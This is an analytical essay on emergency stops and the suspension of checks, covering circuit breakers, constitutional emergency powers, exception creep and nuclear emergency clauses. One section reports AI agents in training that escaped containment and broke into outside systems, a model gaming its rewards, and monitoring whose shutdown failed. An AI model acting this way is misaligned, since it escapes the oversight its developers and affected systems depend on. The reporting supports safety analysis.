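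A trading halt is meant to give people time to check the news, find money and place orders to buy. But the prospect of a halt may frighten them into selling. An investor who plans to sell this week, and sees the index nearing the limit that triggers a halt, may sell at once rather than risk being unable to sell. That pushes the index closer to the limit and gives others the same reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect.

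In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) used a theoretical model to show that traders who bring their trades forward because they expect a halt can make prices swing more. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, where a rule that halts trading after a fall lowers share prices and makes them more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. These models show that the effect can occur if investors behave as assumed, but they don't measure how large it is in a real market.

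One example is a Chinese stock market rule that took effect at the start of January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%, and within minutes of reopening it had fallen 7%. On 7 January it reached both limits again, so quickly that the market was open for only about 15 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

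This looks like a magnet effect, and the rule's design probably made it worse. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do it immediately. But prices might have fallen sharply under any rule, because investors were also worried about the economy and the currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

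The American rule leaves six percentage points between the first trading halt, at a 7% fall, and the second, at 13%. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the index reached the first limit on four days, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, but never the second. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and there was no similar market without halts for comparison. The index also fell further after the halt on the morning of 16 March, closing 12% down.

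The cause of the fall may matter as much as the rule. In 2010, automated programs were making the fall worse by the way they traded with each other, and a five-second pause was enough to interrupt them. In 2020, the bad news came from outside the market and still gave investors reason to worry when trading resumed. After the Flash Crash, advisers to American regulators similarly said that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news moved the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

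### How did AI companies halt their own agents?

In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed that AI agents in training or under test had got into outside computer systems without permission. Both companies stopped some of their own work in response:

| Company | What it stopped | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | In stages, under tighter controls |
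| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic, August | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | By 31 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Mostly by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October |

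Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. When OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each type of work before deciding whether it could resume. Knight, by contrast, left everything running while it looked for the fault.

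OpenAI also adopted a rule for future alarms. If its monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes sense when the machine is the suspected cause, because the teams should stop it if they are unsure, whereas under an ordinary veto it continues if nobody responds.

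The rule soon failed in practice. During a training run on 20 September, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The monitoring had worked, but as at Knight, the warning did not lead to a stop.

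OpenAI then suspended a much wider range of work. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. It decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a new run instead.

While training was suspended, OpenAI had agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. It announced on 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count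 must start from the incident on 20 September, because OpenAI did not announce the pause until the 25th.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar sequence. The company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it added new protections. One is a program that acts when an agent appears to be trying to escape. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic added a similar program to its higher-risk training environments before restarting most of them. On 31 August, some were still paused until people could review them, and others until a better version of the program was ready.

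The company had stopped work for safety reasons earlier in the year too. In February it noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved copy. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Halting gave people time to check, but Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed the software's warnings about an environment as false alarms.

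The companies seem to have been able to pause this work because little outside them depended on it. OpenAI kept working on its customer products during the summer pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told the magazine that the computing used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI says that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors, and that the security work delayed its research.

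Competition also discourages companies from stopping. In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) notes that a company that slows down too much may lose customers to a rival with a better model. She quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of improvised slowdowns. Without such pacing, a company under commercial pressure might stop too late or restart too soon, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

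Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, though no emergency prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days (UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026)).

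In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. He can hold that view and still favour pausing a single training run, because a company can restart a run from a saved copy but may not be able to recover a lead lost to a rival.

### What if the system cannot be stopped?

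All these pauses relied on the company's ability to switch off its own machines. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider what to do if that ability is in doubt. They define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences.

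The RAND team found that developers and governments had no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also disagreed about which abilities make an AI dangerous and which warning signs to look for. Tests before release may miss the danger because a model may behave differently when tested. Containment may also fail if the AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices, and the time to halt it could then run out before the harm is obvious.

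Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They want developers to write down who must escalate an incident and when, and to practise doing so. They ask governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who raise concerns. They also want containment measures that work fast and can adapt to different situations.

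The events of 2026 support several of these proposals. OpenAI told the Australian authorities in September about an incident that had happened in June, according to TechSpot. A reporting deadline could have shortened that delay. A realistic drill might have revealed that the automatic shutdown would fail. OpenAI's 30-minute rule provides one of the missing thresholds, but it covers only when to pause an activity inside one company, not when the company should call for outside help.

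The proposals on containment are harder to assess. Somani and colleagues acknowledge that containing an AI that has escaped control requires technical advances, and nobody can practise a method in a drill before it has been invented. Until such methods exist, the best time to halt a system is while it still runs only on machines that its developer controls. That favours stopping on weak evidence and accepting some false alarms.

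### When is a halt cheap?

In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid distinguishes machines that can be switched off from machines that must keep working until they reach a state of minimum risk. His example of an off switch is the automatic suspension of share trading. A driverless car may need a few tens of seconds to reach the side of the road, and a ship may need several days to reach port. The machine must work properly for all of that time, which is difficult if a fault in the machine caused the emergency.

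A simple rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that a faulty machine does *h* units of harm a minute while it runs, and that having it stopped does *s* units of harm a minute whether or not it was faulty. If *q* is the chance that the machine is at fault, stopping it does less harm on average when

*q > s / h*

The figures below are invented:

| System | *h* | *s* | Stop if the chance of a fault is above |
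|---|---|---|---|
| Share-trading router | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Driverless car that can wait at the kerb | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Driverless car that would block an intersection | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Entire flight-control system of an airliner in the air | 100 | 1,000 | never |

If an automated system can be stopped safely, a slight suspicion that it is the cause is enough reason to stop it. Knight's staff could have stopped the router without knowing what was wrong with it or being sure that it was the cause. Stopping it would also have confirmed the cause, because the unwanted positions would have stopped growing. The robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan could not stop as safely, because halting in a traffic lane created a new hazard.

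Sometimes people can switch off the faulty part and keep the rest running. The crews of the 737 MAX could not stop the aircraft in flight, but they could try to disable the function that was pushing the nose down. This is harder than stopping everything because someone has to identify the right part, and Knight's technicians chose the wrong one.

A stop can also do more harm the longer it lasts. Five seconds without futures trading inconvenienced hardly anyone, but a market that closes for the day leaves investors unable to raise cash they may owe by evening. OpenAI and Anthropic could suspend training for weeks, but a hospital that relied on one of their released models might struggle after an hour. As more organisations depend on a system, stopping it can become unsafe even if its software doesn't change, unless they keep another way of doing the work.

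## When emergency powers suspend checks, does it help, and do the checks return?

People who escape a check during an emergency may have little reason to bring it back, whereas a company that halts a faulty machine usually wants it running again and so has a reason to end the halt.

Governments have the longest record of suspending checks in emergencies. In ancient Rome, the Senate could declare an emergency, and the two consuls who normally governed then appointed a dictator for at most six months. A serving consul could not take the post, and other officials could not veto the dictator's decisions. Today about nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016. A declaration usually shifts power from the legislature and the courts to the executive (the president or the government) and allows the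 executive to restrict some rights.

### Should courts and legislatures defer?

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that during a security emergency, judges should accept almost anything the government does, provided that it has some rational basis. Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, justifies this on the grounds that the executive commands trained forces, knows more about the threat than a legislature or a court, and can act faster and more secretly. He thinks the danger of abuse is smaller than people claim, because presidents have to win elections and can't hide terrorist attacks they fail to prevent, even if they can hide what they do to prevent them.

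The legal scholar Stephen Holmes objects that people need rules most when the stakes are high and time is short. His example is a blood transfusion for his badly injured daughter. One nurse read the blood type from the bag and another read it from the patient's chart, then they swapped and repeated the check. This took time that the patient might not have had, but transfusing the wrong blood is a common and dangerous mistake. Holmes concludes that a government bound by rules will also handle an emergency better than one that improvises.

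Posner replies that rules suit situations that recur. Hospitals have given so many transfusions that they can work out, without time pressure, which checks save the most lives. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government didn't know how many attackers remained or what they planned, and it had no similar case to learn from. Even in a hospital, Posner adds, sensible staff depart from a rule when it no longer fits the facts, such as a rule to wash their hands when the tap water is contaminated.

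This reply also limits Posner's argument. He accepts that a second attack by al-Qaeda would justify less deference than the first, because the government had learned about the group by then. Many emergencies in plants and power grids resemble the transfusion more than the 2001 attacks, because engineers have seen similar ones before. The nurses' check also does well on the value-of-a-check formula because it takes seconds and can prevent a death.

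A review of the book for the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, lists three other criticisms that Posner and Vermeule try to answer: leaders may panic, they may put the burden on minorities, and each emergency may permanently add a little to the executive's power. The reviewer calls their answers cogent but expects many readers to remain uneasy.

Posner is sceptical of checks inside the executive too. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the president on whether a plan is legal. In 2011 its head told Barack Obama that keeping American forces engaged in Libya would break the law on war powers. Obama went ahead, relying partly on officials who disagreed. Posner thinks the office mostly helps presidents do what they already want, because they can ignore unwelcome advice and publish favourable advice. A plant manager who can choose among several engineers' opinions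 before bypassing a safety system has much the same freedom.

### Should officials break the law openly?

The legal scholar Oren Gross would leave the law as it is and accept that officials may sometimes have to break it. Under his proposal, an official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a calamity may commit it, but must then openly admit it. The public, either directly or through its representatives, decides afterwards whether to punish the act or approve it. Gross expects officials to hesitate because they can't be sure of the verdict. He also hopes that arguing about the verdict will make citizens take responsibility for what officials did in their name.

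Masao Yoshida, the manager who kept seawater flowing into a reactor at Fukushima against orders, would have met only half of these conditions. He had a good reason to disobey, but he hid what he was doing.

The weak point in Gross's scheme is its reliance on the public's verdict. A frightened public may approve anything that seems to have worked, especially if the people harmed are unpopular, and an official who expects to be condemned has a strong reason to keep quiet. Gross can reply that uncertainty about the verdict still deters some officials, and that the unchanged law still forbids the next illegal act, but this is persuasive only if the illegal acts come to light. In this respect his scheme suits machines better than governments, because an automatic log can record a departure from the rules even if nobody confesses to it.

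### Can rising majorities end an emergency?

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, wants the law to allow emergency powers but make them progressively harder to keep. He calls his proposal a "supermajoritarian escalator":

| Stage | Support needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not in session | None: the executive acts alone |
| Next two or three months | More than half of the legislature |
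| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

If the legislature does nothing, the powers lapse. Under Germany's constitution, by contrast, a state of defence, declared in response to armed attack, continues until parliament votes to end it. The difference is like that between requiring prior approval and allowing a veto.

Ackerman expects the escalator to influence behaviour long before it ends an emergency. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers with restraint. Legislators who supported the emergency can later say that they have voted for it twice and that this is enough. In Ackerman's example, the emergency ends even though legislators vote 79 to 21 to extend it.

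He recognises that the escalator also gives the executive a stronger motive for secrecy, because it could lose the opposition's votes over a scandal. He would therefore give opposition parties the majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to every document. The committees would report to the other legislators before each vote, in secret if necessary. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would publish its findings within a year.

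A more serious difficulty is that about a fifth of the legislature could end powers the country still needs. Ackerman answers that repeated, devastating attacks would keep the necessary majority together. That may be too optimistic about a bitterly divided legislature. A lower final threshold would reduce the risk, and he wrote in The American Prospect that he is not committed to the exact details. He also foresees that a government might let an emergency lapse and immediately declare another. Under his rules, the new declaration would need the same large majority as the old one, and that requirement would fall only gradually over the following months.

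### Do emergency powers save lives?

Deference makes most sense if the extra powers work. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) tested this on natural disasters, which governments don't cause, though they influence the damage. The data cover up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, with 1,511 observations in the largest sample. Each observation is one country in a year when a disaster affected at least 0.1% of its people.

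The researchers scored each constitution on two scales. One measured how easily the government could declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must agree and what grounds are allowed. The other measured what the government gained by declaring it, such as power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. They then estimated an equation of this form:

*log of deaths = a × log of people affected + b × emergency powers + other factors*

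The other factors included income, population, trade, the type of government, the region and the previous death toll. For the second scale, *b* was positive, so more people died where the constitution offered the government more emergency powers. If those powers saved lives, *b* would be negative. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the association. The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference overall, but in earthquakes, floods and similar disasters, easier declarations also went with more deaths.

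The size of that last effect is hard to judge. Bjørnskov and Voigt write that about 15% of the people affected die where declaring an emergency is particularly easy, but this is probably not a literal death rate, because their equation uses the logarithms of deaths and of people affected. If 15% refers to a coefficient of 0.15, a disaster that affects 10% more people kills about 1.4% more.

Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power and neglect the relief effort. Other results fit this. After large disasters, public spending and regulation grew more where constitutions gave the executive more power, and governments there committed more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. Broad powers may also hinder private relief work.

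However, it made no detectable difference whether the government had declared an emergency. If suspending checks caused the deaths, the effect should have been strongest where governments had suspended them. The estimates for declared emergencies were imprecise, and the researchers suggest that some governments may have used the powers well while others abused them. But the result would also make sense if the constitution were only a sign of other problems with the government. A government that gives itself sweeping powers may also tolerate unsafe buildings or run poor hospitals. One that censors the press may under-report how many people a disaster affected, which would make the disaster look unusually deadly for its size.

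The researchers also checked whether dangerous places adopt stronger emergency powers because they expect more disasters, and found almost no relationship between a country's exposure to disasters and its emergency powers. Their study does not support the belief that wider powers save lives, but it does not establish that the powers kill people.

### Do governments obey their own emergency rules?

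*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) counted 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Governments were more likely to act unlawfully if a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. A hurried government may be tempted to skip the extra approval, but the requirement also adds a rule that can be broken, so the count could rise even if governments behaved no worse.

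The pattern changed during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. They were also more likely in countries with a stronger rule of law and in countries whose constitutions gave the government more room to act. The two studies suggest that neither adding an approval nor loosening the rules reliably keeps officials within the law.

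Having no emergency rules doesn't seem to help either. In earlier work, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies more often than otherwise similar countries. Among countries with such provisions, those that made it easier to declare an emergency did so more often. Voigt argues for writing the rules in advance because they can protect both politicians and citizens from overreacting when frightened.

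As for whether the checks return, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found that, among 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while it was under a state of emergency. The state of emergency may not be the cause, since a war or an uprising can both weaken a democracy and prompt a declaration. A leader who already plans to weaken parliament may also declare an emergency as the first step, and the declaration is still dangerous then because it gives the leader the means to carry out the plan. Many democracies have come through emergencies intact, so decline is a risk and not the usual result.

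### How do exceptions become routine?

National emergencies are conspicuous. In everyday work, an exception can spread without anyone declaring anything.

Between 2003 and 2006, FBI headquarters staff sent telephone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", which asked for customers' call records immediately because of an emergency. Many of the letters stated that subpoenas were already on their way. The US Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2010 that there had often been no emergency and that nobody had requested the subpoenas. The practice had begun in the investigation of the 2001 attacks, when the urgency was real, and a headquarters unit then adopted it for other work. Over time it became more casual. Some telephone company employees worked inside the FBI's offices, and agents sometimes requested records by e-mail or on sticky notes.

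The letters claimed only to postpone the check. But once the agents had the records, they had no practical need for the subpoena. When a check is postponed, someone other than the person who benefited needs to make sure it happens. The law already let telephone companies hand over records voluntarily when someone was in danger of death or serious injury, so the FBI had a lawful way to act quickly in a real emergency.

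Many hospitals' electronic record systems let staff see only the patient files they are expected to need, but include an emergency option that opens other files if the user gives a reason. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system in 2006 and found that staff used this option too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. Most of the reasons staff gave were uninformative or came from a standard list, and the log was too large to search properly for misuse.

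Suppose a hospital reviewer can examine 50 uses of the emergency option a week. If staff use it 10 times a week, the reviewer can check every case. If they use it 1,000 times, the reviewer can check only 5% of cases, and an employee who looks up a neighbour's file will probably get away with it. A hospital that replaces prior approval with after-the-fact review therefore loses both checks if emergency use becomes common.

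Nurses and doctors may have used the option because the ordinary rules kept them from files they needed for routine care, so making it harder to use would not have been enough. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the more informative reasons in the log to work out which access rules to change. If the hospital corrected those rules, fewer people would need the option and reviewers could examine the remaining cases. The FBI's agents, by contrast, were avoiding a legal safeguard that was meant to apply to their work.

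### The coal plant that could not close

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days earlier, the US Department of Energy ordered its owner, Consumers Energy, and the regional grid operator to keep it available for another 90 days. The state and the grid operator had both approved the closure, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan coal power plant, set to close more than a year ago* (2026). POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) reports that the grid operator had not asked the department to intervene.

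The department relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it direct electricity supplies during a war or an emergency. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* explains that the department can act without notice or a hearing. The law also protects companies that obey an order, even if a court later sets it aside. Both provisions make sense in a real shortage, when a grid operator can't wait for legal review. An order that conflicts with environmental law may last only 90 days, but the department can renew it as many times as it considers necessary.

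The department's seventh Campbell order, issued in November 2026, runs until 12 February 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). By then, a measure with a 90-day limit will have lasted almost 21 months through renewals. The National Law Review counts 21 orders under section 202(c) from 1977 to 2024, and 61 in the past two years. Each renewal counts as another order, so the comparison overstates the number of new emergencies. But it shows how little the time limit restrains a department that can renew its own orders.

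The department argues that the emergency is real. It says the plant produced more than 650 megawatts every day before and during a severe winter storm in January 2026, according to T&D World's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Renews Emergency Order*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright claimed that keeping coal plants open had probably saved hundreds of lives. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* reports that environmental groups see no evidence the plant has ever been needed to prevent a blackout. The plant's output during the storm doesn't show that it was needed, since it had been running at that level beforehand. The department would have to show that other power stations could not have replaced that output.

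On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Energy had exceeded its authority (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The judge who wrote the ruling called the emergency power "a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*. The department's regulations define an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity. When it adopted them, it said the power was no substitute for sensible planning by utilities, as the law firm Benesch points out in *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026).

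The court ruled almost 16 months after the first order and more than a year after that order had expired. The department asked the full court to rehear the case and issued the seventh order while it waited. Consumers Energy expects to seek $303 million in costs for the period up to 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy issues seventh order preventing Michigan coal plant closure*, a second-hand report. Grist says the company wants to recover its costs from customers in Michigan and ten other states. The department therefore decides whether there is an emergency and when it ends, while others pay the costs of its orders.

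The same law was applied differently to a power station in Maryland. Unit 4 at the H.A. Wagner plant may normally burn oil for only 438 hours a year, or 5% of the time. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) reports that the regional grid operator, PJM, asked for permission to exceed this limit. The order generally allows this only when PJM declares or expects a specified type of grid emergency, although it also covers running the unit under an existing settlement with the federal energy regulator. The unit must return to its limit when the emergency ends, and PJM must notify the Department of Energy on the next business day.

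Even so, this was the third such order for the unit in 2026. PJM had tried to get the limit changed, but state and federal environmental officials said this would take a long time. As at the Norwegian hospital, people were using an exception partly because the ordinary rule no longer suited their needs. Repeating the exception is quicker than changing the rule, but it skips the wider review that a permanent change would get.

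### How far does this apply to control systems?

Engineers can learn little directly from the disaster study, because the power that mattered most in it was the power to suspend citizens' rights. A reactor controller has no such power and no electoral incentives. The more useful lesson is about who decides that an emergency exists, what they gain from it, and what has to happen for it to end.

A plant can use measurements to settle much of when emergency powers start and end, so nobody has to declare the emergency or give up a power afterward. In a hypothetical plant, a controller could dump an overheating batch without approval only while two separate sensors read above 320°F. The approval requirement would return once both had stayed below that temperature for ten minutes. The Energy Department would have found it harder to renew its orders for the Campbell plant if each had required a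 measured shortage of electricity.

People still choose the trigger, though, and they may benefit from choosing one that is easily met. Approvals slow production, so a manager might lower the threshold from 320°F to 305°F, and the controller would then skip the approval every week without anyone breaking a rule. A simple safeguard is to write down how often engineers expect the exception to occur. If they expect it twice a year and the log shows 50, either they set the threshold badly, the plant is in worse condition than they thought, or somebody is avoiding the check.

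The harm from this depends on why it happens. In the earlier worked cases, suspending a 30-second check gains 25 units in a real emergency and loses 0.4 units when somebody wrongly claims one, because the system is then running normally. On those figures, suspension is worthwhile unless false claims outnumber real emergencies by more than 62 to one. The hospital's position is close to this if most of its staff were opening files for good reasons.

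But people who claim a false emergency to escape scrutiny are more likely to be doing something wrong. If the chance of a wrong action in those cases is 30% instead of 1%, the check would have gained 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 23.6 units each time. Slightly more than one false claim per real emergency would then cancel the benefit of suspending the check. Reviewers should therefore examine a sample of the actions taken under an exception, as well as count how often people use it.

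Ackerman's escalator also applies quite well to an industrial plant. A shift supervisor might be able to suspend a check for one hour, the plant manager for a day, and only someone outside the plant for longer. The later approvers' pay should not depend on output. Review should also finish before the next renewal. An engineer can usually read a controller's log the next morning, whereas a court needed 16 months to judge a 90-day order.

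A trigger based on measurements works only for dangers that somebody has foreseen. Posner's argument about new threats applies here, because a fault that nobody has imagined may not push any reading past its limit until it is too late. A person then has to declare the emergency, and at night that person may be the shift supervisor, who also wants to be free of the check. The Romans separated the person who declared the emergency from the person who gained power by barring serving consuls from becoming dictator. A plant that can't separate these roles at first can end the suspension after an hour unless someone else confirms it.

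## What do written rules allow in an emergency, and what do they keep?

The night-shift supervisor at an American nuclear plant has written authority to break some of the plant's rules in an emergency. The authority comes from an emergency clause, a rule that permits departure from other rules under stated conditions. Pilots, ships' masters, defence officials and European police have clauses of their own. California's rules for driverless cars mostly add duties in an emergency, whereas these clauses remove some:

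| Rule | Trigger | Who must approve first | What people may skip | What they must report, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | Action immediately needed to protect the public, and no adequate permitted action apparent | At least a licensed senior operator | Licence conditions and technical specifications | The departure, to the regulator, within an hour |
| US reactors under Part 53, 10 CFR 53.740(h) | The same | A senior operator or a generally licensed reactor operator | The same | Set elsewhere in Part 53 |
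| US pilots, 14 CFR 91.3 | In-flight emergency that requires immediate action | Nobody | Any rule in the same part, as far as the emergency requires | A written account, if the regulator asks |
| Ships, Collision Regulations, Rule 2 | Special circumstances that make a departure necessary to avoid immediate danger | Nobody | The other collision rules | Nothing under Rule 2 |
| US autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 | Urgent military need | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Most of the senior review | The waiver, to Congress, within 30 days |
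| Live facial recognition, EU AI Act, Article 5 | Duly justified urgency | Nobody outside the police | Prior authorisation, and registration of the system | A request for authorisation, within 24 hours |
| Other high-risk AI, EU AI Act, Article 46 | Urgent reasons of public security, or an imminent threat to life or safety | Nobody outside the police or civil protection service | Prior authorisation to use a system that has not finished its conformity assessment | A request for authorisation, during or after use, without undue delay |

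Under most of these rules, the approver is further from the person acting when there is more time to act. A pilot with a fire on board may have minutes and needs nobody's consent. Reactor operators may have somewhat longer and need approval from someone at the plant. A new weapon takes months or years to develop, and the second-highest official in the Defense Department must approve skipping its review. The EU's rules for the police are the exception, because a search for a suspect can begin without outside approval even though it may last all day.

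All of these clauses allow only people, not automated controllers, to depart from the rules. A reactor's automatic shutdown doesn't need an emergency clause because the reactor's licence already provides for it.

### How does the reactor clause work?

A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which are detailed limits on matters such as how many pumps must be available and how long the plant may run without one. Paragraphs (x) and (y) of section 50.54, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, let the company depart from these limits, or from another licence condition, if it meets four conditions:

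- there is an emergency, and the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety;
- no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent;
- the action is reasonable;
- at least a licensed senior operator approves it before anyone carries it out.

Suppose a plant has lost its normal cooling and the water will fall below the top of the fuel in 40 minutes. The permitted backup pump needs 90 minutes of repairs. The crew can connect a fire pump in 20 minutes, but the technical specifications forbid it. The clause would allow the connection if a senior operator approved it. If the backup pump could start in 10 minutes, the crew would have to use that instead. If the fuel would stay covered for three days, the crew would not immediately need to depart from the specifications, and the company would have time to consult the regulator.

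The words "immediately apparent" mean the crew don't have to prove that no permitted action exists. Searching every procedure for one could use up the 40 minutes. But the wording also makes the clause depend on what the crew can see. A senior operator misled by the same instruments as everyone else, as the supervisors at Three Mile Island were, could approve a harmful departure in good faith.

The clause removes the need for the regulator's prior consent but still requires a check on site. Someone in the control room can answer in seconds, whereas officials elsewhere would first need the situation explained. Paragraph (z) requires immediate notice to the regulator of the events listed in section 50.72, which has long set a limit of one hour for departures from the technical specifications. A written report follows within 60 days.

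The check may be weaker than it looks, because the clause doesn't require the proposer and the approver to be different people. If the senior operator thinks of using the fire pump, he or she can both propose and approve it. The approval then adds responsibility but doesn't provide a second opinion.

### Does rank count for more than a licence?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) addressed a disagreement over who decides when a more senior manager is present. A template for plant security plans, which the regulator's staff had approved in 2004, required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval. Some people in the industry thought this contradicted the regulator's earlier position.

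According to the draft, the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they don't need an operator's licence or a senior operator's agreement. The draft traces this reading to the explanation that accompanied the rule in 1983. A company may still require both the senior operator and the more senior person to agree, as the template did.

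This lets rank outweigh training, which is questionable. On aircraft carriers, by contrast, authority in busy periods moves to whoever has the necessary skill. As at Fukushima, the more senior person may know more about the whole site but less about a particular pump. When there is time for a short conversation, the template's requirement for two people seems better because it combines both kinds of knowledge.

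### Newer reactors and national security

Part 53, a newer set of rules for commercial reactors, has an emergency clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*. The clause sets almost the same conditions as the older one but lets more people approve a departure from the licence. Some plants under Part 53 are "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which are meant to limit an accident without depending on their operators. These plants are staffed by generally licensed reactor operators instead of senior operators. One of them can approve a departure, so it still needs a person's approval beforehand.

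The same section lets a plant adjust its output to follow demand from the grid only if an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system with cautious settings can immediately refuse a demand that would challenge safe operation. An automated system may veto an outside request, though only a licensed person can approve breaking the licence. Allowing the automated veto fits the case for automatic protection, since refusing extra demand usually keeps the reactor in a state that its designers have analysed.

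Both sets of rules also have a clause for national security emergencies, which only Congress or the president can establish, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. In the older rules, paragraph (dd) allows a departure when it is immediately needed to meet national security objectives and no permitted action that would meet them is immediately apparent. A senior operator must approve departures under paragraph (x), but that requirement doesn't mention departures under (dd). The main check is therefore on who can declare the emergency, and the objectives may be unrelated to reactor safety.

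### What if the plant can wait a few hours?

A pump breaks down at a reactor that is otherwise running well. The technical specifications give the company three days to repair it or shut down the reactor, but the repair will take five. Nobody is in immediate danger, so paragraph (x) doesn't apply. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to such cases, *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019), describes full operation and complete shutdown as the two safest conditions and warns that moving from one to the other, as a shutdown requires, can add risk.

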